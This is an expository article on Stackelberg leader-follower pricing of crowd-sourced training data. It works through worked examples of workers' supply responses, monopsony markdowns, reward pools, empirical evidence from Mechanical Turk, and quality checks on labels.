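# Stackelberg pricing of training data bought from crowd workers, and how learning agents find the buyer's price

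## Buying training data as a leader-follower game

Stackelberg pricing of training data is a model of how one buyer pays many people for data to train a machine-learning system. The buyer announces a price per unit of data, each worker decides how much to supply at that price, and the buyer trains the system on the data they supply. The model is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 studied markets where one firm commits to a decision before its rivals move.

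Suppose a parcel company wants software to spot damaged boxes in photographs, but its photographs have no labels saying which boxes are damaged. It offers five cents per labelled photograph on a crowd-work site, a hundred people decide how many to label, and the company trains a model on the labelled photographs. Commercial labelling services work in much the same way. A customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, who hires from the public crowd picks a price per task from a drop-down list, and each worker receives that amount for each task. According to AWS's *Set up your workforce*, the suggested prices depend on how long a task takes, and three workers label each item unless the customer changes the number.

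The buyer is the leader. It wants to maximize the value of the labels minus what it pays for them, and in the simplest version of the game it knows each worker's labelling cost. The workers are the followers. Each worker knows their own cost in time and tedium, sees the price before acting, and wants to maximize pay minus cost.

Cong, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines*, call this a buy-side marketplace, with many providers and a single buyer who runs the exchange. They add that most pricing studies leave out competition from rival buyers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, point out that whoever holds data can copy them at almost no cost. This matters a great deal for resale but little for the parcel company, which is really buying labour, because the labels it wants do not exist until somebody makes them.

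In the simple pricing game, the buyer offers a price per label and so treats every label as equally good. Cong and colleagues stress that some crowd workers answer at random, and that the buyer usually has no true answers to check against. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (2014) addresses this harder problem with a model in which workers choose a level of effort that the buyer cannot observe.

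### Why it matters who moves first

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others have chosen. In a Nash equilibrium everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that followers respond optimally, and the followers' responses to it. Backward induction finds this equilibrium by working out the followers' best response to every commitment the leader could make, then choosing the commitment that gives the leader the highest payoff after the followers respond.

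*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the difference with a small game. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at the same moment. Up is better for player 1 whichever column player 2 picks (1 instead of 0 in Left, 3 instead of 2 in Right). Player 2 can see this and picks Left, so they end at (1, 1), the only Nash equilibrium. Now suppose player 1 commits first. Player 2 would respond to Up with Left and to Down with Right, giving player 1 a payoff of 1 or 2, so player 1 commits to Down. Although Down is worse for player 1 in both columns, committing to it doubles player 1's payoff because it changes what player 2 does.

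Announcing Down without committing to it would achieve nothing. If player 2 believed the announcement and picked Right, player 1 could switch back to Up and collect 3, so a sensible player 2 ignores it. The parcel company has the same problem. If it could set the payment after receiving the labels, its best response would always be to pay nothing. Workers who foresaw this would label nothing and the company would end up with no model, so a posted price helps the company only because the company is bound to pay it.

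Conitzer also shows that a leader can sometimes do better by committing to choose at random with fixed odds. If player 1 commits to playing Down with probability 0.51 and Up otherwise, player 2 still prefers Right, and player 1 averages 2.49. This works only if the follower knows the odds but not the outcome of the draw. Crowd workers see the actual price before they start, so a buyer who already knows their costs gains nothing by drawing prices at random.

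With many followers, each commitment by the leader sets off a game among them. That game may have several equilibria, and the leader's best choice then depends on which one the followers reach, a problem that Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) treat formally in *Oracles & Followers*. A price per unit mostly avoids this problem, since one worker's pay does not depend on how much the others supply. The problem can arise again if the buyer instead fixes a total reward pool and splits it in proportion to contributions. In the phone-sensing model that Yang, Xue and colleagues (2012) present in *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones*, every extra hour one user contributes shrinks everyone else's share. They prove that the users' game still has exactly one Nash equilibrium for any size of pool, so the platform can predict the response and choose the pool accordingly.

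### What the data are worth to the buyer

Write Q for the total amount of data and p for the unit price. The buyer's payoff is V(Q) − pQ, the value of the data minus the payments. Most of the models give V a concave shape, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. A common choice is

V(Q) = a ln(1 + bQ),

where a sets the scale in money and b sets how quickly the returns fade. Cao, Gao and Huang (2025), in *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, use this form for model accuracy and multiply it by a factor that converts accuracy into revenue. The next unit is worth ab/(1 + bQ), which has fallen to half its starting value by the time Q reaches 1/b.

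Suppose that for the parcel company, a is $2,000, b is 0.001, and each of the hundred workers labels 20 photographs for every cent of the price.

| Price per label | Labels supplied | Payments | Value of the data | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 4,000 | $80 | $3,219 | $3,139 |
| 5 cents | 10,000 | $500 | $4,796 | $4,296 |
| 10 cents | 20,000 | $2,000 | $6,089 | $4,089 |
| 20 cents | 40,000 | $8,000 | $7,427 | −$573 |

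The second column shows the workers' best response and the last shows what the buyer bases its choice on, so reading the table from left to right is backward induction. Five cents is the best of these four prices. At that price the company gets 10,000 labels, and one more would be worth about 18 cents to it, well above the five cents it pays. But attracting more labels would mean paying a higher price for all of them, including those it would have got anyway.

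Other models apply diminishing returns twice. Yang and colleagues, and later Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2019) in *Crowdsensing Game with Demand Uncertainties*, apply one logarithm to each person's contribution and another to the sum. The inner logarithm captures diminishing returns on one person's work, and the outer one captures diminishing returns on the number of people. Before scaling, 100 units from one person are worth about 1.7, while one unit from each of 100 people is worth about 4.3 in total. Giving more value to work spread across many people seems right for noise readings across a city. It is less obviously right for photographs of parcels, where the simpler form, in which only the total counts, may work better.

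There is fairly good evidence that the performance of large models is a concave function of the amount of training data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the formula that researchers use most for language models, in which loss (the prediction error that training reduces) equals a fixed floor plus one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks as a power of the amount of data. Like the logarithm, this formula has diminishing returns. But if the buyer values data by how much they reduce loss, the floor puts a maximum on their total value, whereas a logarithm increases without limit. Over a narrow range the two are hard to tell apart, especially when the exponent is small. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports an exponent of only 0.03 for training sets of 5,000 to 1 million images, after leaving out training runs that got stuck. With that exponent,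 doubling the data removes about 2 percent of the loss above the floor.

In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of data by training a tiny language model of fixed size on nested sets of news text, each twice the size of the last. About 30 percent of the data gave roughly 90 percent of the accuracy that the full set gave. Someone who had bought the text at a flat price would have spent about 70 percent of the money on the last tenth of the accuracy. The buyer can also train on the same data again, which improves performance by less with each pass (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026), so new data compete with a free but inferior substitute. The same batch is also worth more to a buyer who owns little data. The simulated data market in *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) models this by making the value of each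 offered unit fall as the buyer's stock grows.

The evidence is weaker for the smaller, labelled datasets that a crowd typically supplies. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the error of standard classifiers changes with the size of the training set, across 265 datasets of mostly tabular data. In about 14 percent of the curves, more data made the model worse at some point or the returns did not diminish steadily. The test counts a violation only when the statistical evidence is strong, so the true share could be higher. The rate was 1.9 percent for gradient-boosted trees, 27.9 percent for a basic neural network and 45.7 percent for quadratic discriminant analysis, an older statistical classifier. A parcel company could therefore assume a concave curve with some confidence if it trains boosted trees on tabular records, but it should be warier if it trains a small neural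 network.

Pretraining loss also does not reliably predict how well a model performs the practical tasks that the buyer's customers pay for. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that performance on such tasks followed a close linear trend in pretraining loss only 39 percent of the time. The buyer's revenue may therefore not change smoothly even when loss does.

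The pricing proofs rely on V being concave. When it is, and total payments rise ever faster with the quantity bought, the buyer's payoff has a single peak, so any price that beats its neighbours is the best price overall. If the value curve has a bump or a sudden jump, a buyer who raises the price step by step can stop at the wrong price. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes curves that get worse with experience to forgetting, or to a distribution that shifts during learning. The second cause could well arise in a crowd market, since a new price may attract different workers who label differently. The logarithm still seems a reasonable default, though it is an assumption about the value curve rather than a measurement of it.

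### Three kinds of data work, and what the buyer cannot see

The pricing models come from three literatures, including mobile crowdsensing and crowd labelling. In mobile crowdsensing, which Yang and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues study, phone owners let their devices record things such as noise or traffic. They give up battery and computing power and risk their privacy, because the readings carry location tags. In crowd labelling, the buyer already owns the raw items and pays for human judgement, so workers give up time and attention, and the buyer worries about careless work.

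Federated learning differs from other ways of buying training data because the buyer never receives the data. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the model's parameters, which the buyer combines into one model. Payment often takes a different form too. In the game that Cao and colleagues study, the buyer announces a total budget, splits it among the model owners according to how much data each one used, and leaves the owners to hire workers who gather the data. The payments therefore depend on an amount of data that the buyer cannot count for itself.

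In all three, the buyer does not know the workers' costs. To reach the equilibrium in Zhan and colleagues' model, the platform would need to know four things about every phone owner: the cost of running the phone, the value the owner gets from using it, its spare capacity, and how the owner's own demand for it varies. Zhan and colleagues consider this impossible in many practical situations. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) likewise treats incomplete information as the realistic case and the one that makes incentives hard to design. For the parcel company, this means the second column of the table is blank. The company can fill it in only by posting a price and counting the labels that come back, and each trial costs money.

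Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving decisions by this kind of trial. At each step, a program called the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to raise its total reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. In data pricing, the state might be the recent prices and the quantities they brought in, the action is the next price, and the reward is the value of that round's data minus the payments. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts this with dynamic programming, the classical method for decisions over time, which requires knowing in advance how the environment responds to each action. Reinforcement learning needs only samples of what happened, but its progress is slower and less certain. Rawat also warns that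 such algorithms can settle on a poor policy without giving any sign of it, in which case a data buyer's price would stop changing while it was still wrong.

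## How workers respond to a price per unit of data

The parcel company's table assumes that each worker labels 20 photographs for every cent of the price. That number depends on the worker's cost of labeling, and different assumptions about this cost lead to very different supply responses.

### When each label costs more than the last

Suppose a worker labels q photographs at p cents each, and the total cost in time and tedium is (k/2)q², where k measures how quickly the work becomes tiresome. The worker's payoff is pq − (k/2)q². One more photograph brings in p and costs about kq, so the worker carries on until kq equals p, which gives

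q = p/k.

At five cents per photograph, a worker with k = 0.05 supplies 100 photographs. The pay is $5.00, and the time and tedium cost the worker the equivalent of $2.50, so the worker is $2.50 better off. In this model, the cost is always half the pay. A worker with k = 0.1, who finds the task twice as burdensome, supplies 50 at the same price. Total supply is the price multiplied by the sum of 1/k over all workers.

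Supply proportional to price makes the buyer's calculations easy, but it has some odd consequences. Everyone does a little work at any price above zero, and doubling the price always doubles the output. The elasticity of supply (the percentage change in quantity for a 1 percent change in price) is therefore always 1.

Costs may also not rise at all when the task is short. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, timed people doing a simple clicking task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where buyers post small jobs and workers choose among them. Completion times barely changed after the first task. If every label costs a worker the same, they do nothing when the price is below that cost and as much as the buyer allows when it is above. Horton and Chilton cite an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which workers could sort up to 100 sets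 of pictures and, when the pay was high and the task easy, sorted over 90 on average.

Total supply can still rise smoothly with the price if workers differ in their reservation wage, the lowest hourly pay for which a person will do the task. Each price increase then brings in a few more people, who each work as much as they can. The buyer sees much the same upward slope as in the quadratic model, where a higher price instead makes each person work longer.

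### Selling something you might need yourself

In the phone-sensing model of Zhan and colleagues, costs rise because sensing uses battery and computing power that the phone's owner may want, rather than because of boredom. The owner has τ units of battery and computing power left, and using a unit costs c whatever it is used for. The owner's own use, for games or films, is worth δ per unit, but the owner does not know in advance how many units they will want. F(y) is the probability that they want y units or fewer.

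Suppose the owner has already sold x units and has τ − x left. Selling another one earns p − c. The owner will miss that unit only if their own demand turns out to exceed what they have kept, which happens with probability 1 − F(τ − x). Since a unit of own use is worth δ − c after running costs, the owner keeps selling until

p − c = (δ − c)(1 − F(τ − x)).

The right-hand side grows as the owner sells more, because there is less in reserve and a greater chance of running short. Solving for x gives the supply response

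x = τ − F⁻¹((δ − p)/(δ − c)),

where F⁻¹ turns a probability back into an amount. This holds only between two prices. Below c + (δ − c)(1 − F(τ)) the owner sells nothing, and above δ the owner sells everything.

Suppose an owner has 20 units, a running cost of 0.2 per unit, an own-use value of 0.8 per unit, and own demand that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 25 units. Even if the owner sells nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that own demand exceeds the 20 units. Selling the first unit therefore costs the owner 0.2 to run it plus 0.12 in expected lost own use (20 percent of 0.8 minus the 0.2 running cost), so the owner starts selling at a price of 0.32.

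| Price per unit | Units sold | Units kept | Chance of running short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 33% |
| 0.50 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 13.75 | 6.25 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.00 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

At a price of 0.30, well above the running cost, workers sell no data. Doubling the price from 0.40 to 0.80 multiplies sales by six, but raising it from 0.80 to 1.00 adds a quarter to the bill without bringing in more data. The elasticity at 0.50 is about 2.8, nearly three times that of the quadratic model.

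The rising part is a straight line only because demand is uniform. An owner who almost always needs about ten units would sell the spare ten at just over the running cost, then keep the rest until the price approached 0.8. A buyer testing prices on such owners would see a flat stretch in the middle and might wrongly conclude that they had nothing left to sell.

### Splitting a fixed pool

Supply responds differently under the shared reward pool of Yang and colleagues. In their model, owner i supplies tᵢ hours of sensing at a constant cost of cᵢ per hour. If the pool is R and all owners together supply T hours, owner i's payoff is R·tᵢ/T − cᵢtᵢ.

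An extra hour gives owner i a larger share but also makes T bigger, which dilutes the hours that owner i has already put in. The net gain from the extra hour works out at R(T − tᵢ)/T². Each participant sets this equal to their own cost. Adding these equations over all n participants, and writing C for the sum of their hourly costs, gives the total:

T = (n − 1)R/C.

Putting T back into each participant's equation gives the individual contribution:

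tᵢ = T(1 − (n − 1)cᵢ/C).

This is positive only if cᵢ is less than C/(n − 1), which equals R/T, the amount the pool actually pays per hour. So owners take part when their hourly cost is below this rate and drop out otherwise. To find who takes part, Yang and colleagues sort the owners by hourly cost, start with the two lowest, and add the next owner as long as that owner's cost is below the rate the current group would earn.

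Suppose the pool is $81 and four owners have costs of $1.00, $1.50, $2.00 and $3.00 an hour. The first two alone would earn $2.50 an hour, which is enough to attract the third. With three owners the rate falls to $2.25, so the fourth stays out.

| Hourly cost | Hours supplied | Payment | Payment minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 20 | $45 | $25 |
| $1.50 | 12 | $27 | $9 |
| $2.00 | 4 | $9 | $1 |
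| $3.00 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The $2.25 rate results from the workers' game, not from a price the buyer posted. The buyer cannot change it by spending more, since R does not appear in C/(n − 1). A pool of $162 would buy 72 hours instead of 36, at the same $2.25. With a pool, the buyer chooses how much to spend and then finds out the rate, whereas with a posted price it chooses the rate and then finds out how much it has spent.

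The rate does depend on who participates. If another owner with a cost of $1.50 joins, the rate falls to $2.00, the owner whose cost is $2.00 leaves, and the buyer gets 40.5 hours for the same $81. When many participants have similar costs, the effective rate falls almost to cost. A hundred identical owners would together keep 1 percent of the pool as profit.

Pools are also harder for workers to respond to. Under a posted price, workers need to know only their own costs, but under a pool, the right number of hours depends on how much everyone else works. The $2.00 owner should supply 4 hours if the others supply 32, and none if the others supply 41. Workers have to guess the others' hours, and if they keep correcting their guesses, the total can swing instead of settling. The scheme also fails with a single participant, who could sense for one minute and collect the whole $81.

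### What real crowd workers do

Workers on Mechanical Turk seem to respond to pay much less than any of these models suggest. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) uses two methods to estimate the elasticity of the labour supply facing a single buyer, and puts it at around 0.1. (Monopsony is a buyer's power to set wages.)

In one approach, Dube and colleagues collected about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and measured how fast each disappeared from the site. Batches that pay well may differ in other ways, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict the pay and the time to completion from each batch's description and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted filled slightly faster than predicted, with an elasticity of about 0.08.

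The other method was to reanalyse five experiments that had set pay at random. In three of them, researchers recruited workers with a generic task, asked who wanted to hear about future work, and then offered different groups the same new job at different rates, with no group able to see another's offer. In one, researchers showed a review-labelling job to three groups of 600 workers at three, four and five cents, and 357, 351 and 371 workers accepted, respectively. In another, the job was to think of uses for a brick, and 52 percent of workers offered nothing did it, compared with 69 percent of those offered 25 cents.

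With an elasticity of 0.1, a parcel company that gets 10,000 labels at five cents each would get roughly 10,700 at ten cents, compared with 20,000 under the quadratic model. This estimate calls for some caution because the sums are small, the volunteers had already said they wanted more work, and the data are about a decade old. But the two methods agree despite having quite different weaknesses, so a low elasticity for this site is hard to dismiss.

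Dube and colleagues suggest that workers have strong personal tastes in tasks, or find it too laborious to compare them because the site does not let them sort jobs by real hourly pay. Horton and Chilton's clicking experiments fit the second explanation fairly well. Workers clicked back and forth between two bars in blocks of ten clicks, for a rate that fell with each block, and could stop at any time. In one experiment, moving the bars apart raised the time per block from about 6 seconds to about 11, which nearly halved the hourly wage, but people still did as many blocks.

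In another experiment, Horton and Chilton tripled the pay. Because the rate halved every ten blocks, a worker with a fixed reservation wage should have done about 16 more blocks, but the average rose by only about three. Horton and Chilton attribute the small increase to "target earners", who work towards a set sum. A third of the better-paid group stopped when their earnings were a whole number of cents divisible by five, compared with the 22 percent expected by chance. Target earners can reach their target sooner at a higher rate and stop, so they may supply less as the price rises, which cannot happen in the posted-price models above.

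Horton and Chilton also used the stopping points to estimate reservation wages. The median was $1.38 an hour, and a quarter of the workers would have accepted about 32 cents an hour. The fitted distribution gave an elasticity of 0.43 at the median and 0.28 at the 75th percentile. The elasticity falls because a buyer who already pays well has fewer people left to attract. These estimates are higher than Dube and colleagues' figure, but they cover everybody who might see the offer and depend on the fitted curve. I would put more weight on the direct comparisons of acceptance rates.

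Workers also remember what a buyer used to pay. Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler (2023), in *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes*, recruited 1,168 people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe pictures of German text at 15 cents each. After six pictures, they raised the rate to 18 cents for a random third of the workers, cut it to 12 for another third, and left it unchanged for the rest. The cut made workers 18 percentage points more likely to quit immediately, while the raise made them only 8.5 points less likely to. A buyer who tries a higher price and then returns to the old one may therefore end up with fewer workers than it started with.

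The reason given for a price cut also affects whether workers accept it, at least in a small experiment by Chen and Horton, in *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?* They paid workers ten cents a paragraph to transcribe three paragraphs, then offered three cents for a fourth. With no explanation, 7 of 17 workers accepted, compared with 17 of 23 who were offered the fourth at ten cents. Reasonable-sounding explanations largely removed the difference, but telling workers that the buyer wanted the job done as cheaply as possible made more of them quit. When the next paragraph simply appeared with the new price and workers were not asked for a decision, all 26 in the group transcribed it. In the models, workers respond only to the current price.

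Workers also in effect earn less than the posted price, because some of their time is unpaid. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks and found median earnings of about $2 an hour, counting time spent looking for tasks, doing work that buyers rejected, and working on tasks they never submitted. Somebody who spends half their time this way in effect faces half the posted price. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a later report by the Communications Workers of America, lists waiting for work and unpaid training among the problems of U.S. data workers.

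Much AI training work now pays by the hour, at far higher rates. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The better-paid workers described in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do the work in the evenings. Their reservation wages presumably differ a great deal, as a smooth supply curve requires.

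Rates for similar work also vary widely between buyers. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertised pay for roles open to U.S. residents and found that the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, offers ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. These figures come from a job board and show offers, not earnings, and a category that broad surely covers some very different jobs. Still, if workers moved readily to whoever paid most, the lowest-paying platforms would struggle to find anyone, so the gaps are compatible with a low elasticity.

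Large pay cuts also happen in data work. Late in 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits contractors to train AI models, ended a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and offered them places on a similar one. The base rate fell from $21 an hour to $16, a cut of 24 percent, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Mercor gave reasons with the offer, including steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. A contractor who switched told Forbes that the tasks were nearly identical, while Mercor's head of communications called the contractors' claims inaccurate, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

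### What a unit price does not buy

A price per label is the same for careful and careless labels, so the fastest workers earn the most per hour. Suppose a worker needs 20 seconds to look properly at a photograph of a parcel and two seconds to click at random. At five cents a label, the careful worker makes $9 an hour and the random clicker makes $90. At ten cents, they make $18 and $180, so a higher price increases the extra money a worker can make by clicking at random.

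In the experiments, paying more did not improve the quality of the work. Mason and Watts found that higher rates increased output but not quality, and they suspected that high pay had changed what workers believed about the task. In the transcription experiment of Doerrenberg and colleagues, accuracy was around 97 percent whether people earned 12, 15 or 18 cents a picture. This high accuracy should not be credited to the piece rate, because buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject a submission and pay nothing, whatever price they offered. Unfair treatment may reduce quality somewhat. Chen and Horton found signs of sloppier work among people who had accepted a pay cut after hearing that it was for the sake of profit, though the groups were small.

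Checks reduce what a worker can earn by clicking at random. Suppose each batch contains ten photographs whose answers the parcel company already knows, and the company pays for the batch only if the worker gets at least nine of them right. Someone who guesses between "damaged" and "undamaged" passes about 1 percent of the time, so random clicking now earns about $1 an hour. A careful worker who is right 95 percent of the time passes in 91 percent of cases and earns about $8.20 instead of $9. The check discourages random clicking, but it also lowers honest workers' pay, and some of them will supply less or leave.

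Horton and Chilton think that in most crowd work, a buyer who can spot and refuse bad work removes the incentive to shirk, and then only has to set a price that attracts enough workers. This is reasonable for transcription, where a buyer can compare the text with the picture, but less convincing for labels that have no known answer. For those, Cong and colleagues explain, the buyer first has to estimate each worker's accuracy and then tie pay to the estimate.

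Qiu, Squicciarini and Hanrahan (2019), in *Incentivizing Distributive Fairness for Crowdsourcing Workers*, model crowd work as a leader-follower game. The buyer first sets a curve that ties pay to the share of a worker's tasks it approves. Pay is zero below a floor, rises along the curve, and reaches the full amount at a target. With a floor of 50 percent and a target of 90 percent, for example, a worker with 70 percent of tasks approved receives 57 percent of the full pay. Each worker then chooses how much effort to put in, given the curve and their dislike of effort.

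Under this arrangement, the buyer decides which work to approve, and a buyer who rejects good work saves money and may keep the data. This is the commitment problem again, since a posted price doesn't bind a buyer who can refuse to pay it. Qiu and colleagues propose that the platform rate buyers by how readily they approve work and show workers the ratings.

Paying by the hour, as the AI-training platforms do, removes the incentive to rush but gives workers a reason to work slowly, so the buyer has to check the time they take as well as their answers.

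Language models make checking harder. A worker who has a model answer every question can go nearly as fast as the clicker and still get most of the check photographs right. If the model is accurate, the parcel company gets good labels but pays human rates for them, when it could have run the model itself for much less. If the model is less accurate, its mistakes will tend to be the same for everyone who uses it. The usual safeguard of sending each photograph to three workers would then be weaker, because a majority vote removes errors only when people make them independently.

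## The buyer's best price when workers' costs are known

The parcel company compared four prices for a label and found that five cents was best. A buyer who knows the workers' costs can use algebra to do the backward induction and find the best of all possible prices.

### Ten workers and one buyer

Suppose ten workers can each supply q units of data at a cost of 5q². (Prices, costs and payoffs are all in the same unit of money.) At a price of p, one more unit brings a worker p and costs them 10q, so each worker stops at q = p/10. Together the ten supply

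Q = p.

The buyer values Q units at 24 ln(1 + Q). It can foresee how much the workers will supply, so it can write p wherever Q appears, and its payoff becomes

24 ln(1 + p) − p².

As the price p rises, the buyer's value grows at a rate of 24/(1 + p) and its payments grow at a rate of 2p. The two rates are equal when p(1 + p) = 12, so the best price is 3. At that price, the buyer gets 3 units, pays 9 and has a payoff of 24.27. In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the buyer sets a price of 3 and each worker's best response is to supply 0.3 units.

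| Price | Units bought | Payments | Value of the data | Buyer's payoff | Workers' pay minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 26.37 | 22.37 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 33.27 | 24.27 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 38.63 | 22.63 | 8.00 |
| 4.42 | 4.42 | 19.58 | 40.58 | 21.01 | 9.79 |

The buyer's payoff changes slowly near its maximum, so a price a third below or above the best one reduces it by only 7 or 8 percent.

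### Why the buyer stops at three units

At a price of 4.42, the last unit is worth exactly what the buyer pays for it, and every earlier unit is worth more. But the buyer's payoff at that price is 21.01, about 13 percent lower than at a price of 3.

The buyer stops at three units because it pays everyone the same price. To get a fourth unit it has to raise the price from 3 to 4, so it pays 4 for the new unit and 1 more for each of the other three. The fourth unit therefore costs 7 but is worth only 5.36, whereas the third cost 5 and was worth 6.90.

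The same reasoning works for any supply curve. Write V′(Q) for the value of the next unit and ε for the elasticity of supply. One more unit costs the buyer its price, p, plus the increase on all the other units, which comes to p/ε. Setting this total equal to V′(Q) gives

p = V′(Q) · ε/(1 + ε).

In the ten-worker example, the supply elasticity ε is 1 and the next unit is worth 6, so the best price is half of that, or 3. The parcel company's supply also has an elasticity of 1 in the quadratic model, so the company's best price is about 6.8 cents, half of the 13.7 cents that the last label is worth.

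*Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025) derives the same rule for a firm that hires staff at a single wage. The economist Joan Robinson, who developed the theory in 1933, called ε/(1 + ε) the exploitation index, although a higher index means that workers get more of what they produce. The markdown is the gap between the wage and the value of the last unit, divided by that value, and is 50 percent in the example. Some economists instead divide the gap by the wage, as *Monopsony power in the labor market* does, which would make the example's markdown 100 percent.

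When supply is less elastic, the best price is lower. Dube and colleagues calculate from their elasticities that workers on Mechanical Turk receive less than 20 percent of the value of what they produce. Suppose the parcel company gets 10,000 labels at five cents and faces an elasticity of 0.1. Its best price is then about 1.8 cents. At that price it would still get about 9,000 labels, the last of them worth about 20 cents to the company.

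Such numbers may not be literally accurate. The 20 percent figure assumes that buyers fully exploit their power over pay, and nobody observed what the work was worth to them. Kline notes that such estimates often imply implausibly large profits, and that supply is usually more elastic over several years than over a few months. A company that cut its price from five cents to 1.8 cents would also face the resentment that pay cuts caused in the transcription experiments. The low elasticities therefore predict the effect of a small raise better than that of a large cut.

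### Who gains and who loses

Compared with a price of 4.42, a price of 3 makes the buyer 3.26 better off and the workers 5.29 worse off. The difference of about 2 is lost because workers don't supply some units that they could have supplied for less than the units were worth to the buyer.

Because the buyer's payoff is flat at its peak, a small raise barely lowers it. Raising the price from 3 to 3.1 lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.02 and increases what workers earn above their costs by 0.31. Kline calls this the crux of the classic argument for minimum wages. With a minimum price of 4, the buyer would buy 4 units instead of 3, since buying less would no longer bring the price down. A minimum of 6 would be too high. The buyer would buy only 3 units, because any more would be worth less than 6 to it, even though workers would supply 6 units at that price.

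The argument is weaker if the workers would otherwise be doing something useful. Someone who labels more parcels may label fewer medical scans, so a higher price for parcels could move them away from more valuable work. Dube and colleagues report that the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, has introduced a minimum wage for crowd work.

The markdown also explains why buyers may complain of a shortage. At a price of 3, the buyer would take more units, since the next one is worth 6 to it. It could get them by raising the price, but that would lower its payoff.

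### When the budget runs out first

Suppose the buyer has a budget of 4. Payments at a price of p total p², so the highest price the buyer can afford is 2, at which it gets 2 units and a payoff of 22.37. The payoff rises with the price up to 3, so the buyer should spend the whole budget. A larger budget would raise the payoff, because one more unit of money would buy data worth about 2.

The best price is the same for any budget of 9 or more. A buyer with a budget of 16 does better to spend 9 and keep 7, because spending all 16 means paying a price of 4, which lowers its payoff to 22.63.

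For a buyer who can't keep unspent money, such as one with an expiring grant, the best price is the highest one the budget allows, which in this example is the square root of the budget. To find it, the buyer needs to know how much workers will supply at each price, but not what the data are worth.

Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction for auctions, in which phone owners name their own prices. With a fixed budget, the buyer treats payment as a limit instead of a cost to weigh against value. They note that a buyer could try many budgets and keep the one with the highest payoff, which in the ten-worker example would again give 9. They warn that in an auction this may give phone owners a reason to misstate their costs.

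### When there is exactly one best price

A best price exists if supply changes smoothly with the price and the buyer loses money at very high prices. In the example, the buyer's payoff is zero at a price of zero and negative above about 7.1, so it must be highest at some price in between. If supply jumps, a best price may not exist. Suppose every worker has a cost of exactly 2 per unit and refuses to work for exactly 2. Then 2.01 is better for the buyer than 2.02, 2.001 is better still, and there is no best price. Modellers avoid this by assuming that an indifferent worker accepts.

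When the buyer's value is logarithmic, there is only one best price if each extra unit adds more to the total payments than the one before. Kline shows that the workers' supply Q meets this condition if 1/Q is a strictly convex function of the price. Many common supply curves satisfy this, including the straight line in the example.

Mixing different kinds of workers can break the condition. Suppose each unit is worth 10 to the buyer. Hobbyists will supply 4 units at any price from 1 upwards, and professionals will add 5 units once the price reaches 6. The buyer earns 9 × 4 = 36 at a price of 1 and 4 × 9 = 36 at a price of 6, but only 20 at a price of 5. A buyer who started at 1 and raised the price in small steps would turn back when its payoff fell. Kline reports surprisingly little direct evidence on the shape of real supply curves, so it is hard to say how common such cases are.

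Zhan and colleagues prove that their phone-sensing game has exactly one equilibrium, with a separate price for each phone owner. They do this by showing that the buyer's payoff is concave in the prices. The concavity follows partly from the set-up, because each additional unit of data from an owner is worth less than the last, and each price increase applies to a larger quantity. It also requires each owner's supply to grow more and more slowly as the price rises.

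In Zhan and colleagues' model, an owner sells until the risk of running short for their own use matches the price. A price increase adds less supply when the owner's demand is more likely to fall close to the amount they have kept, because selling a few more units then raises that risk more. Owners keep less as the price rises, so their supply grows more slowly at higher prices only if small demands are at least as likely as large ones. Zhan and colleagues therefore assume that the probability density of an owner's own demand never increases as demand grows.

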